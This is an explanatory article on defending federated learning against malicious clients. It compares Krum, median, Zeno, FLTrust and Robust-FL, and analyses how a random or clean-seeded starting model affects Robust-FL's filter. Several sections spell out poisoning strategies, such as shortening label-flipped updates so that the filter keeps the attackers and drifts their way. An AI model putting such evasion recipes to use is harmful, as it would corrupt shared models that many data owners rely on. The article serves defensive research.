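# Choosing a trusted reference model at the start of federated learning

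## Federated learning, malicious clients and the server's need for a reference

Federated learning is a method for training a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. The owners' machines, called clients, may be phones, hospital computers or a bank's servers. A central server sends the clients a shared model, each client trains it on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results. The name and the standard procedure come from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, who wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports later deployments, including next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard and credit-risk prediction at the lender WeBank.

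Because the clients keep their data private, the server cannot check their work, and a malicious client can send arbitrary updates to damage the model. Many defences therefore compare each update with a reference the server trusts, but it is hard to obtain the first reference before any training has taken place.

### One round of training

For present purposes a neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, which one can write as a vector $w$. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current global model $w_t$ to a group of clients. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, starts from $w_t$ and makes many small adjustments, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of its own examples. It ends with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

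$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the participating clients hold, so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. The difference $g_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is client $k$'s update. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the server gets the same $w_{t+1}$ by adding the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$. Most work on attacks is in terms of updates.

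The starting model matters even when every client is honest. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 600 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a lower loss (a numerical measure of error) on the full training set than either network. So the server has to issue a common first model $w_0$, usually a vector of random numbers.

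### How one client can steer the average

Suppose ten clients carry equal weight, and consider a single parameter. Nine honest clients send an update of +1. The tenth would like the average to be −5, so it sends −59, and (9 − 59)/10 is −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case in one line. If the server combines the clients' vectors as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, with no $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, and the last client wants the outcome to be some vector $U$, it sends

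$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i$$

and the sum is exactly $U$. Choosing the weights more cleverly does not help. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but for that it would need to know which client is malicious.

Exact control of this kind requires knowledge of everyone else's updates, which a real attacker may not have, but cruder control requires much less. Cao and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A fifth of the clients sent greatly enlarged updates, and when the server used plain averaging, the finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer on practically every targeted image.

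### What the attacker can do

Most of this literature assumes that the server is honest and that the danger comes from the clients. In the typical setting described by Cao and colleagues, an attacker controls some clients, either fake ones it has enrolled or real ones it has taken over, and these can send the server anything. The server receives every update but cannot see any client's data and does not know how many clients are malicious. In the hardest version, the attacker also knows the honest clients' data and updates and the server's rule for combining updates. Malicious clients (called Byzantine in the older terminology of distributed computing) may collude, for instance by all sending nearly the same vector to make each other's updates look credible.

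Papers differ on how many clients may be malicious. Blanchard and colleagues require them to be a minority, whereas *Shielding Federated Learning* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2022) allows more than half, provided at least one client is honest. The server must also be able to read each update separately. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), this is possible only without secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals the combined result but hides the individual updates. The survey also covers dishonest servers and eavesdroppers, which a reference held by the server does not protect against.

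Some attacks aim to make the model worse overall. In label flipping, a malicious client systematically changes the labels of its examples and then trains as usual, which produces a harmful update. In sign flipping, the client reverses its update, which pushes the model away from what the client's data support. The reversed update is exactly as long as the original, so a limit on length alone misses it, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*. Small-perturbation attacks keep each malicious update within the natural spread of the honest ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes these as hard to detect but less damaging. However, a bias too slight to notice in any one round can accumulate if it always points the same way.

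A backdoor attack is narrower. It makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input, but otherwise behave normally. In one test, Li, Cheng and colleagues used the sentence "I ate a sandwich" as the trigger for a model that sorts tweets into positive and negative. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Overall accuracy can stay high, so accuracy alone will not reveal a backdoor.

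### Why honest clients disagree

Real clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from client to client, because people photograph different things and write in different ways. Honest updates therefore differ too, which makes a malicious one harder to catch. If each client's data were a random sample from one common pool (IID), honest updates would look roughly alike and a malicious one would be fairly easy to catch.

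Cao and colleagues simulate this with the ten digits of MNIST by splitting 100 clients into ten groups, one per digit. An image of a five goes to the "five" group with probability 0.5 and to each of the other nine groups with probability about 0.056, then to a random client within the group. With 60,000 training images, a client in the "five" group gets roughly 600, including about 300 fives and about 33 of each other digit. McMahan and colleagues used a more skewed split, in which most clients held only two of the ten digits.

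An honest client from the "five" group will send an update that pushes the model strongly towards predicting fives. Both this update and one from a client that has flipped its labels will look unusual to the server, which has no direct way to tell them apart.

### Comparing clients with one another

The earliest defences used no outside reference and looked for agreement among the clients instead. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the coordinate-wise median, in which the server takes the middle of the values the clients sent for each parameter separately. In the ten-client example above, the median is +1, and the −59 has no effect.

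Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand. It then selects the update with the smallest total. Krum has to leave out the distant updates because otherwise a few colluders could submit vectors far away to shift the centre of the group, and another colluder could submit a vector at the shifted centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so with 100 clients it covers at most 48 malicious ones.

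The median and Krum both perform poorly on non-IID data, even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a small example in which an odd number of clients each hold a value, about half of them +1 and the rest −1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1. They then trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST with 20 honest clients. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The two robust rules had in effect learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the others. When five of 25 clients copied one honest client's update, Krum fell to 37% and the median to 64%, while plain averaging stayed near 93%. Inspecting a copied update could not have exposed it, because the update itself was genuine.

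As a partial remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues shuffle the updates into small buckets, average within each bucket and apply the robust rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the raw updates do. However, one malicious client corrupts its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs can grow in proportion to the bucket's size. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, still includes a step to even out honest updates before applying rules like Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best-scoring updates.

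Evening out does not remove the need for an honest majority. Of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, 16 require malicious clients to be in the minority. Even an honest majority is not always enough in practice. With a fifth of the clients malicious on non-IID CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues could raise the median's error rate from 25% to 75% and Krum's from 54% to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. They attribute these failures to the methods having "no root of trust", since any client could be malicious and agreement between clients therefore proves little.

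### What a server can compare updates with

The server can instead hold a reference of its own, most simply a model $r$ that should be close to what an honest client would return. It computes the distance $\lVert w^k - r\rVert$ for each client's model $w^k$ and discards clients whose distance is too large. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li et al., 2022) bases its reference model on a public dataset. Robust-FL, the method in *Shielding Federated Learning*, uses an estimator that predicts the next global model from earlier ones. Both methods require someone to choose a distance threshold, and an honest client with unusual data may exceed it.

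A server can also hold a direction of change, $g_0$, and measure the angle between it and each update through the cosine similarity:

$$c_k = \frac{\langle g_k, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}$$

The cosine between a client's update and the reference direction $g_0$ is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, so flipping the sign of an update also flips the sign of its score. Making an update a hundred times longer doesn't change its cosine, so a defence based on angle has to control length separately. FLTrust gets $g_0$ by training on a small clean dataset held by the server, and *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) gets its reference direction the same way.

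Instead of asking where an update lies or points, the server can try it out. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update $u$ to the current model $x$ by

$$\text{Score}(u,x) = f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the loss on a few examples that the server holds and $\gamma$ is the size of the step. (Zeno's updates are gradients, which point uphill, hence the minus sign.) The first two terms measure how much the loss falls if the server applies the update, and the last penalises large changes. An honest update earns its score however many other clients disagree with it, so the method can work with a single honest client. It has two conditions, though. The server must discard at least as many updates as there are malicious clients, a number it does not know, and its examples must be representative of the whole task. A backdoor may also pass the test,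 since clean examples do not contain the trigger.

The remaining option is to compare updates with a profile of normal behaviour. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a model centrally on a public dataset, recorded its updates, and taught a second network to compress and reconstruct such updates. Poor reconstruction suggests that a client's update is abnormal, so the server drops every update whose reconstruction error exceeds the round's mean. Taken literally, this rule drops some clients in nearly every round, even when all are honest. The server can also build the profile from clients' past behaviour. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector predicts each client's model from historical models and flags the client if its actual model diverges from the prediction over several rounds. The same paper finds that existing detectors often flag honest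 clients as malicious, especially when backdoors and general sabotage occur together.

### The circularity

All of these references depend on something clean. Distance from a model is informative only if malicious clients had no part in making that model. A direction or a score needs clean data, and a profile needs either clean data or a stretch of uncorrupted past rounds. But the training itself is meant to produce a clean global model. Li, Wan and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing an initial value for their estimator, and concluded that in federated learning "there does not exist a true global model at all".

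Clean data would give the server a reference that doesn't depend on the clients, but researchers disagree about how practical it is to obtain. Cao and colleagues think it is affordable to hire people to label about a hundred examples, and they note that Google has had employees type on its keyboard for a similar purpose. *FL-OA* (2026) describes the need for clean data as an obstacle to real-world use and gives the dataset to an outside auditor. After some rounds of training, a server without clean data can use the models it has already built, if they are sound, but in the first round it has only $w_0$, a vector of random numbers.

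## How a random starting model can turn the reference toward malicious clients

Robust-FL, the method Li and colleagues present in *Shielding Federated Learning*, shows the difficulty of the first round clearly because it computes its reference with a short formula and filters clients using one number for each. Li and colleagues list the choice of a starting value among the method's main challenges and warn that a bad one will make the estimator "converge towards the malicious local models". Their remedy is to train $w_0$ briefly on ten or twenty clean examples before the first round. All their experiments start from a model trained this way, so they do not measure the danger of a random start. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the danger also depends a good deal on what the malicious clients do in the first round.

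### The estimator and the filter

Robust-FL treats the global models $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ as a time series and forecasts the next one by exponential smoothing, a technique common in production and economic forecasting. The server keeps two running averages. It forms the first by mixing the newest global model with the previous average:

$$s_t^{(1)} = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}^{(1)}$$

It then smooths that average in the same way:

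$$s_t^{(2)} = \alpha s_t^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}^{(2)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value gives more weight to recent models. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST and chose 0.8.

While the global model moves steadily, $s^{(1)}$ trails behind it and $s^{(2)}$ trails about twice as far behind, so the server can use the gap between them to correct for the lag. It estimates the model's current position as $2s_t^{(1)} - s_t^{(2)}$ and its movement per round as $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\big(s_t^{(1)} - s_t^{(2)}\big)$. Adding the two gives the estimator:

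$$\hat w_{t+1} = \frac{(2-\alpha)\,s_t^{(1)} - s_t^{(2)}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ this is $6s_t^{(1)} - 5s_t^{(2)}$.

When the clients return their models, the server scores each one by its distance from the estimator, $\lVert w_{t+1}^k - \hat w_{t+1}\rVert$. It then runs k-means, which here splits the scores into two groups so that each score lies close to its own group's mean. The server averages the models in the group nearer the estimator and discards the others. The cut-off thus adapts to each round's scores, but k-means always finds two groups unless all the scores are identical, so the server discards at least one model in every round, even without an attack. The server also ignores the size of each group, because Robust-FL is meant to withstand a malicious majority and so must keep the nearer group even when it is the smaller one.

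### The first test measures only length

The two averages need starting values. Forecasters usually take the mean of the first few observations, but the server has not yet observed any clean global model. If it sets both averages to $w_0$, the formula gives $6w_0 - 5w_0$, so the first estimator is simply the starting model. Every client also starts its training from $w_0$. Its score in the first round is therefore

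$$\lVert w_1^k - \hat w_1\rVert = \lVert w_1^k - w_0\rVert = \lVert g_k\rVert$$

which is the length of its update. Direction plays no part.

The same is true when the server has trained $w_0$ on clean data. A seed changes only whether malicious updates are likely to differ from honest ones in length, not what the first test measures.

From the second round on, direction matters. Working through the averages with $\alpha = 0.8$ gives

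$$\hat w_2 = 1.6\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_0 = w_1 + 0.6\,(w_1 - w_0)$$

The server's reference is now $w_1$ plus 0.6 times the model's last step. A client that starts from $w_1$ and sends the update $g_k$ has the score $\lVert g_k - 0.6(w_1 - w_0)\rVert$, so the filter favours clients whose updates point in the same direction as those accepted in the first round. If the accepted updates came from malicious clients, other clients working toward the same malicious goal are more likely to be accepted.

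A recent filter, FLANDRE, uses length in every round. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, measure each client's distance from the previous global model, sort the distances into two clusters and drop the clients in the farther one. They report that clean and compromised clients have comparable distances in the early rounds and increasingly different ones later. FLANDRE therefore accepts every client during a warm-up period and relies on a clean majority to move the model in the right direction. After that, length works well. With 20 of 100 clients compromised, the best F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) on one set of network traffic was 0.823 with the filter and 0.630 without it. However, the compromised clients in this experiment merely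 had malware traffic in their training data, and none adjusted its update to get past the filter.

### Why length is uninformative at a random start

The reason lies in how a classifier learns from a label. Its last layer holds one row of weights per class. It multiplies these by a vector of features $h$ that the earlier layers have extracted from the input, and converts the results into a probability for each class. Write $p$ for the list of probabilities and $e_y$ for the list with a 1 at the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the error at the output as $p - e_y$. The gradient for the last layer, as Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write it, is the average over a client's $n$ examples of this error times the features. If $p_{i,c}$ is the probability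 the model gives to class $c$ on example $i$, the gradient's row for class $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i} p_{i,c}\,h_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h_i\Big)$$

Suppose that an untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of 0.1, whatever the input. The row for class $c$ then becomes

$$0.1\,\bar h - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h_i$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the client's feature vectors. The first term is the same in every row. Now let a malicious client change every label $i$ to $9-i$, the attack in the Robust-FL experiments. The sum over its threes moves to the row for six, the sum over its sixes moves to the row for three, and likewise for the other pairs. The gradient contains the same ten rows in a different order, and its length is exactly what it was before. This holds even if the client has many threes and few sixes.

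The errors on single examples show how training changes this. When the model gives all ten classes equal probability, the error vector is −0.9 at the label and 0.1 in the other nine places, so its length is $\sqrt{0.81 + 9\times 0.01} \approx 0.95$ whether the label is correct or false. If training then raises the probability of the true class to 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other classes, the error has a length of about 0.11 for a correct label and 1.34 for a false one. The gradient from a client with flipped labels now works against what the model has learned, and at the output it is about twelve times as long as an honest client's.

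*Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) supports the first half of this account experimentally. In a single-layer network, the length of an example's gradient is the length of its error times the length of its input. At a random start the errors have nearly equal lengths, so the gradient's length mostly reflects the input's. In three implementations of deeper networks, Kirsch ranked the CIFAR-10 images by gradient length before training and got nearly the same order as when ranking them by the length of their vectors of pixel values. Kirsch was testing a 2021 claim by Paul and colleagues that gradient lengths at a random start identify the images most worth training on. Those lengths did no better than a random choice, whereas lengths from a partly trained network were useful. Kirsch also found a software bug that would explain the earlier result, because it loaded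 the trained network when the untrained one was requested. This work did not involve flipped labels, but it shows the same change from an uninformative gradient length to an informative one.

Real untrained networks do not always give uniform predictions. Perifanis and Pavlidis put a random output layer on an image model already trained on other data, and tested it on ten classes of sketches. Its loss was about 8.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in five thousand for the right class. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.3, so the model was, in their words, "confidently wrong rather than uninformative". With such a model, an honest label and a flipped one can produce errors of quite different lengths. If the flipped label matches the model's confident guess, the malicious client's error is close to zero, while the honest client's error is about 1.4.

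Such differences do not favour the honest side, however. Swapping the labels three and six has the same effect on training as keeping the labels and swapping the output weights for three and six. Random initialisation normally draws the weights of all classes from the same distribution, so the network with swapped weights is as likely a starting point as the original. Over many random starts, the updates of a client that swaps labels in pairs therefore have the same distribution of lengths as they would with honest labels. This holds for both the first gradient and the complete update after many local steps. In any one run, the server has a single $w_0$, which may happen to lengthen one side's updates, and the server has no way to determine which side's.

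The equality depends on the client swapping labels in both directions. Jebreel and colleagues study one-way relabeling, in which a client labels all its cats as dogs and leaves the dogs alone. This changes the gradient at a uniform start, because the row for cats loses all its examples and the row for dogs gains them. But an honest client with no cat photographs and twice the usual number of dog photographs would produce a similar imbalance, and the server has to expect such clients when data is non-IID.

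In large networks, a one-way label flip may not show in the length of the whole update even when it shows in the output layer. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network with 11 million weights on its CIFAR-10 images twice, first honestly and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The complete updates had lengths of 351,123 for the honest run and 351,107 for the malicious one. The lengths were 72.94 and 100.23 in the output layer alone, and 23.38 and 64.43 in the rows for the two affected classes. They expect the gap in those two rows to stand out more as training continues, because the errors for the other classes shrink while honest and malicious clients keep pulling these two in opposite directions. Robust-FL computes its distances over the complete model, so it may miss a difference that a defence confined to the output layer would catch.

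A server that uses a signal other than distance can have the same trouble in the first round. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) have each client report how accurately the global model predicts its local labels. A client that trains on flipped labels should report low accuracy, but it can lie by scoring the model on its original labels. They prove that no detector using only these reports can then do better than chance if the model has not learned from the flipped labels, which is always the case in the first round. In later rounds, the model has learned from some of the flipped labels and makes more mistakes on the client's true ones, so even a false report may be slightly low.

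### The loop in one number

A model with a single weight shows how a first mistake perpetuates itself. Suppose honest data favour the value +10 and flipped labels favour −10. In each round, a client moves the weight a tenth of the way from the value it received to the value its data favour, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. This is only an illustration, since a real network has thousands or millions of weights and honest clients disagree among themselves.

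Suppose the server starts from $w_0 = 0$. Honest clients return +1 and malicious clients return −1, so both have moved by 1.0 and the filter cannot rank one above the other. The malicious clients can break the tie by moving less. If they return −0.5, their score is 0.5 against 1.0 for the honest clients, so the server keeps the malicious clients and discards the honest ones. The new global model is −0.5, and the next estimator is $1.6\times(-0.5) - 0.6\times 0 = -0.8$.

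| Round | Model sent out | Estimator | Honest clients return (distance) | Malicious clients return (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 (1.0) | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.55 (1.35) | −1.45 (0.65) |
| 3 | −1.45 | −2.16 | −0.305 (1.855) | −2.305 (0.145) |

The malicious clients have to hold back only in the first round. In the second, they take their full step and are still closer to the estimator than the honest clients, who are trying to raise the weight again. The gap widens in the third round. As the model gets worse, honest clients have more to correct, so their updates grow longer and look more suspicious. After ten rounds, the weight is about −6.3.

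A malicious client with real data can easily shorten its update. It can train on the correct labels first, measure the length of that honest update, and scale its harmful update to be shorter. In this idealised setting, one malicious client is enough. If 29 honest clients all score 1.0 and one malicious client scores 0.5, k-means puts the malicious client in its own group, and that group is selected. Real honest updates vary in length, so the nearer group would probably include some honest clients with short updates, which would reduce the damage.

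Now suppose the server starts from $w_0 = 9$, close to the honest optimum. Honest clients are 1 away from their optimum and move by 0.1, while clients with flipped labels are 19 away from theirs and move by 1.9. The length test, which could not separate the two groups when the server started from zero, now separates them easily, and the server discards the flipped updates.

### What carries the mistake forward

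The random model $w_0$ disappears from the averages quickly, so it does not do its harm by staying in them. Its weight in $s_t^{(1)}$ is $(1-\alpha)^t$. When $\alpha = 0.8$, this is $0.2^t$, or 20% after one round, 4% after two and 0.03% after five. In the estimator, its weight is $0.2^t(1-4t)$, or −0.6 after one round, −0.28 after two and about −0.006 after five.

The starting model has a lasting effect through the server's decisions about which clients to accept. The clients it accepts in the first round determine $w_1$, which is the starting point for every client's next update and the main component of the next estimator. That estimator then determines which clients the server accepts in the second round. By the tenth round of the example, the weight on $w_0$ in the first average is about one in ten million, yet the server is still discarding every honest client.

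Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this kind of loop well before Robust-FL, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They consider a network monitor that keeps a centre, accepts any data point within a fixed radius of it, and shifts the centre towards each point it accepts. An attacker can drag the centre in a chosen direction by always placing the next point at the edge of the accepted region on that side. If the centre is the mean of all accepted points, $i$ attack points added to $n$ clean ones move it by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii. With 1,000 clean points, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 attack points. If the monitor gradually discounts old points, the shift is $i/n$, where $n$ is now the length of its memory. With a memory of 1,000 points, the same shift takes 3,000 attack points.

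The discounting rule is $c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$, where $x$ is the new point. This is first-order exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 1/n$. Robust-FL's value of 0.8 would correspond to a memory of $n = 1.25$ points, so a single accepted point at the edge would move the centre by 0.8 of a radius. The comparison is loose, because Robust-FL has no fixed radius and also extrapolates. Even so, the short memory that removes the effect of a bad $w_0$ from the averages within a few rounds also makes them easy for malicious clients to shift.

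Kloft and Laskov have a more reassuring result for the case where the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the points. As long as the monitor accepts all the honest points, they keep pulling the centre back, and its expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies a fifth of the points, this limit is a quarter of a radius. The protection fails if the centre moves so far that many honest points fall outside the radius, because the attacker then supplies most of the points the monitor accepts. To guard against this, they watch the rate of false alarms and, if it gets too high, stop learning and reload a safe earlier state. They also assume that the centre starts at the mean of the honest points. A federated server with a random $w_0$ doesn't start there and has no safe state to reload, and in the one-number example the honest clients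 are already outside the radius in the first round.

The loop can run even without an attacker. Rahman and colleagues tested a version of their defence that lowers the trust placed in clients whose reported accuracy is below average and eventually excludes them permanently. All 20 clients were honest, but their shares of CIFAR-10 were strongly skewed, so clients with many examples of a hard class reported low accuracy. Over successive rounds, the server excluded an average of 18.3 clients, and the model's final accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 57.6% for plain averaging. Presumably each exclusion removed examples of a class the model was already bad at, which lowered the accuracy reported by the remaining clients that held that class.

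They largely fixed this by comparing each client's accuracy with the accuracy expected from its mix of classes, and the server then excluded no honest clients. But the expected accuracy comes from the clients' own reports. When malicious clients hold most of the examples of a class, they shift the expected accuracy towards their own and hide part of their shortfall. When the data was strongly skewed and 40% of the clients were malicious and lied in their reports, the full defence found one of 24 attackers over three runs.

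### When the loop does not start

A random start does not always let the attacker take over the model. If malicious clients only flip their labels, their first-round updates are not systematically shorter or longer than honest ones. The filter then splits the clients by accidental differences, and the group it keeps is in effect a random sample. In the one-number example with 30% of the clients malicious, such a sample would typically average $w_1 = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, which gives an estimator of 0.64. In the second round, honest clients return 1.36 and malicious ones return −0.64, which are 0.72 and 1.28 away from the estimator. The server therefore keeps the honest clients, and the feedback now favours them.

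With 60% malicious clients, the same calculation gives $w_1 = -0.2$ and an estimator of −0.32, and the malicious clients win the second round by 0.86 to 1.14. Against plain label flipping, a random start therefore reduces Robust-FL to something like majority rule. This is a serious loss for a method whose main attraction is that it can cope with a malicious majority, but it is milder than the warning by Li and colleagues might suggest.

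Cruder attacks fail at a random start as well. Greatly enlarged updates get high scores from the first round on. So do the sign-flipped models in the Robust-FL experiments, where a malicious client multiplies its complete model, rather than its update, by −0.8. A network's random weights are not all zero, and one round of training usually changes them only a little, so the reversed model lands on the far side of the origin. For example, if a single weight starts at 3 and an honest client returns 3.7, a client that reverses this result sends −2.96. Their distances from the estimator are 0.7 and 5.96. If the malicious client had reversed only its update, it would have returned 2.3, also at a distance of 0.7, and the filter could not have distinguished it from an honest client.

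An attacker who knows the length of the honest updates can also start the loop from a well-trained model, though it has to take small steps for several rounds before it can move freely. From $w_0 = 9$, honest clients move by 0.1, so a malicious client that returns 8.95 has the lower score, and the server keeps it. In the second round the malicious client cannot take its full step, which would land at about 7.06, far from the estimator at 8.92. But the server would accept anything down to about 8.79, and if the malicious clients go close to the limit each time, they can reach about 8.44 in the third round and 7.76 in the fourth.

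## Training the first model once on a small clean dataset

A server can break the circularity by training its first model on a few clean examples before any client takes part. Li and colleagues chose this approach for Robust-FL, mainly for practical reasons. They call collecting such a dataset "toilless" because the server can use public data, label some examples by hand or accept a few from volunteers. Clients who don't volunteer reveal none of their data. DiverseFL, an earlier defence, requires clients to hand over a sample of their data so that the server can check their updates, and Li and colleagues object that this "violates the original intention of FL". Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that a server needs a public dataset anyway to design the network, so obtaining the clean examples would take almost no extra work.

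Using the data only once also saves time. Over 1,000 rounds, Robust-FL took 16.05 hours, about the same as plain averaging. Zeno, which tests every client's update on the server's examples in every round, took 20.52 hours. The saving is smaller compared with a method such as FLTrust, which trains on clean data once per round. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust added only 6.4% to the running time of plain averaging.

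### The seeding step

The server draws $w_0$ at random as usual, trains it for a few passes over the clean examples, and sets both of the estimator's running averages to the result. It then sends this model to the clients and never uses the examples again.

Li and colleagues considered two ways of doing without clean data. The first is to average the first few observed values, as forecasters usually do. Here those values would be global models that the server built before it had a working filter, so malicious clients could directly shape the starting value. *GShield* (2025) does rely on the first rounds in this way, but it assumes that no client is malicious during an initial "Safe Round" phase. The second is to start from the random model itself, which Li and colleagues reject because the first estimator would then be random too and give the server no guidance.

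### What Robust-FL achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method on two image collections:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 30 | 60 |
| Malicious share | 40%, 50%, 60% | 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Clean seed images | 10 | 20 |
| Training on the seed | 10 epochs (full passes) | 25 iterations |
| Federated rounds | 100 | 1,000 |

In most runs, each client received a random share of the training images, so the data were IID. Under label flipping on MNIST, Robust-FL reached about 98% accuracy even when 60% of the clients were malicious, almost the same as a run without attackers. Zeno did about as well. Multi-Krum tolerated 40% malicious clients, but its accuracy collapsed at 50%. Under sign flipping, Robust-FL and Zeno again came close to the attack-free run, while the methods that compare clients with one another failed once half the clients were malicious.

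Robust-FL's clearest advantage over Zeno was on non-IID data. Li and colleagues split MNIST using Cao and colleagues' grouping scheme, but raised the probability that an image goes to its own digit's group to $q = 0.95$. With half the clients malicious, Robust-FL's accuracy stayed close to that of the attack-free run, while Zeno's was 15–30% lower.

This result is surprisingly good. With 30 clients and ten groups, only three clients specialise in each digit. If 15 malicious clients are picked at random, they have about an 11% chance of including all three specialists in a given digit, so on average about one digit would lose nearly all its honest examples. Either each digit kept an honest specialist in these runs, or the few examples held by other clients were enough to learn it.

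The method is sensitive to the smoothing constant $\alpha$. With half the clients flipping labels on MNIST, accuracy after 30 rounds was 96% at $\alpha = 0.8$, 83% at 0.9 and below 45% for values under 0.3. The estimator's value in the second round is $w_0 + 2\alpha(w_1 - w_0)$, which may explain why a small $\alpha$ fails. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the estimate falls short of the current model $w_1$, and the filter favours clients whose updates would undo the server's last step.

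Li and colleagues attribute the drop at $\alpha = 0.9$ to an estimator that stays too close to the current global model and makes too little use of history. But by the same formula, the second-round estimator is ahead of the current model by 0.6 of the last step at $\alpha = 0.8$ and by 0.8 of it at $\alpha = 0.9$, so overreaction to the latest round seems a likelier cause. A clean seed did not make up for a badly tuned estimator, and in practice a server must choose $\alpha$ without knowing which attack it will face.

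### How much of this is due to the seed

Every Robust-FL run started from a seeded model, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of seeding. *Where to Begin?* (2022) compares random and pretrained starting models across 15 federated optimisation methods, but without attackers.

The best indirect evidence that the seed helps is the label-flipping run with 60% malicious clients. Under label flipping, the majority tends to win from a random start, but here the honest minority won. Something must have favoured it in the early rounds, most likely the seed. The sign-flipping runs don't show whether the seed helps, because the filter also catches sign-flipped models from a random start.

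Ten images, at best one per digit, could have such an effect because the seeded model does not have to be good. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The error vector for a single example then has a length of about 0.84 if the label is correct and 0.97 if it is false, so a flipped label produces an error about 15% longer. Each MNIST client held about 2,000 randomly assigned images, so honest updates probably had similar lengths, and a difference of this size could be enough for the filter to detect. On non-IID data, honest updates vary more and could hide the difference.

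This explanation applies only to attackers who make no effort to look honest. In a stronger attack, called "A Little Is Enough", malicious clients add very little noise to an honest model. On CIFAR-10, the best competing defences were 10–15% less accurate than Robust-FL when 30% or 40% of clients were malicious, and the competing defences failed at 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that Robust-FL resists this attack, but they did not test the attack with more than half the clients malicious. The claim that Robust-FL withstands a malicious majority was therefore tested only with cruder attacks. The seed probably helps little against this attack, because a slightly perturbed model is about as close to the estimator as an honest one, wherever training began.

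The seed also has little effect on the running averages after a few rounds, and the server never retrains on the clean examples to check whether the global model has drifted. If malicious clients get past the filter later, the method has no way to correct the model. Li and colleagues did not test backdoors, which are a particular concern here because a client can plant one while training mostly on correct labels.

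They also did not test FLTrust, the most obvious comparison, which uses a similar kind of clean dataset in every round. They list it in a table of existing methods and criticise it for reducing the weight of suspicious updates without identifying the malicious clients. That is a real difference in design, but it doesn't show which method produces the better model.

Robust-FL's filter discards the farther group of models even when every client is honest, and Li and colleagues do not compare it with plain averaging in that case. The loss of accuracy may be small. Li, Cheng and colleagues made this comparison for their own detector, which also drops some clients in nearly every round, and found a negligible loss.

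### References that stay fixed

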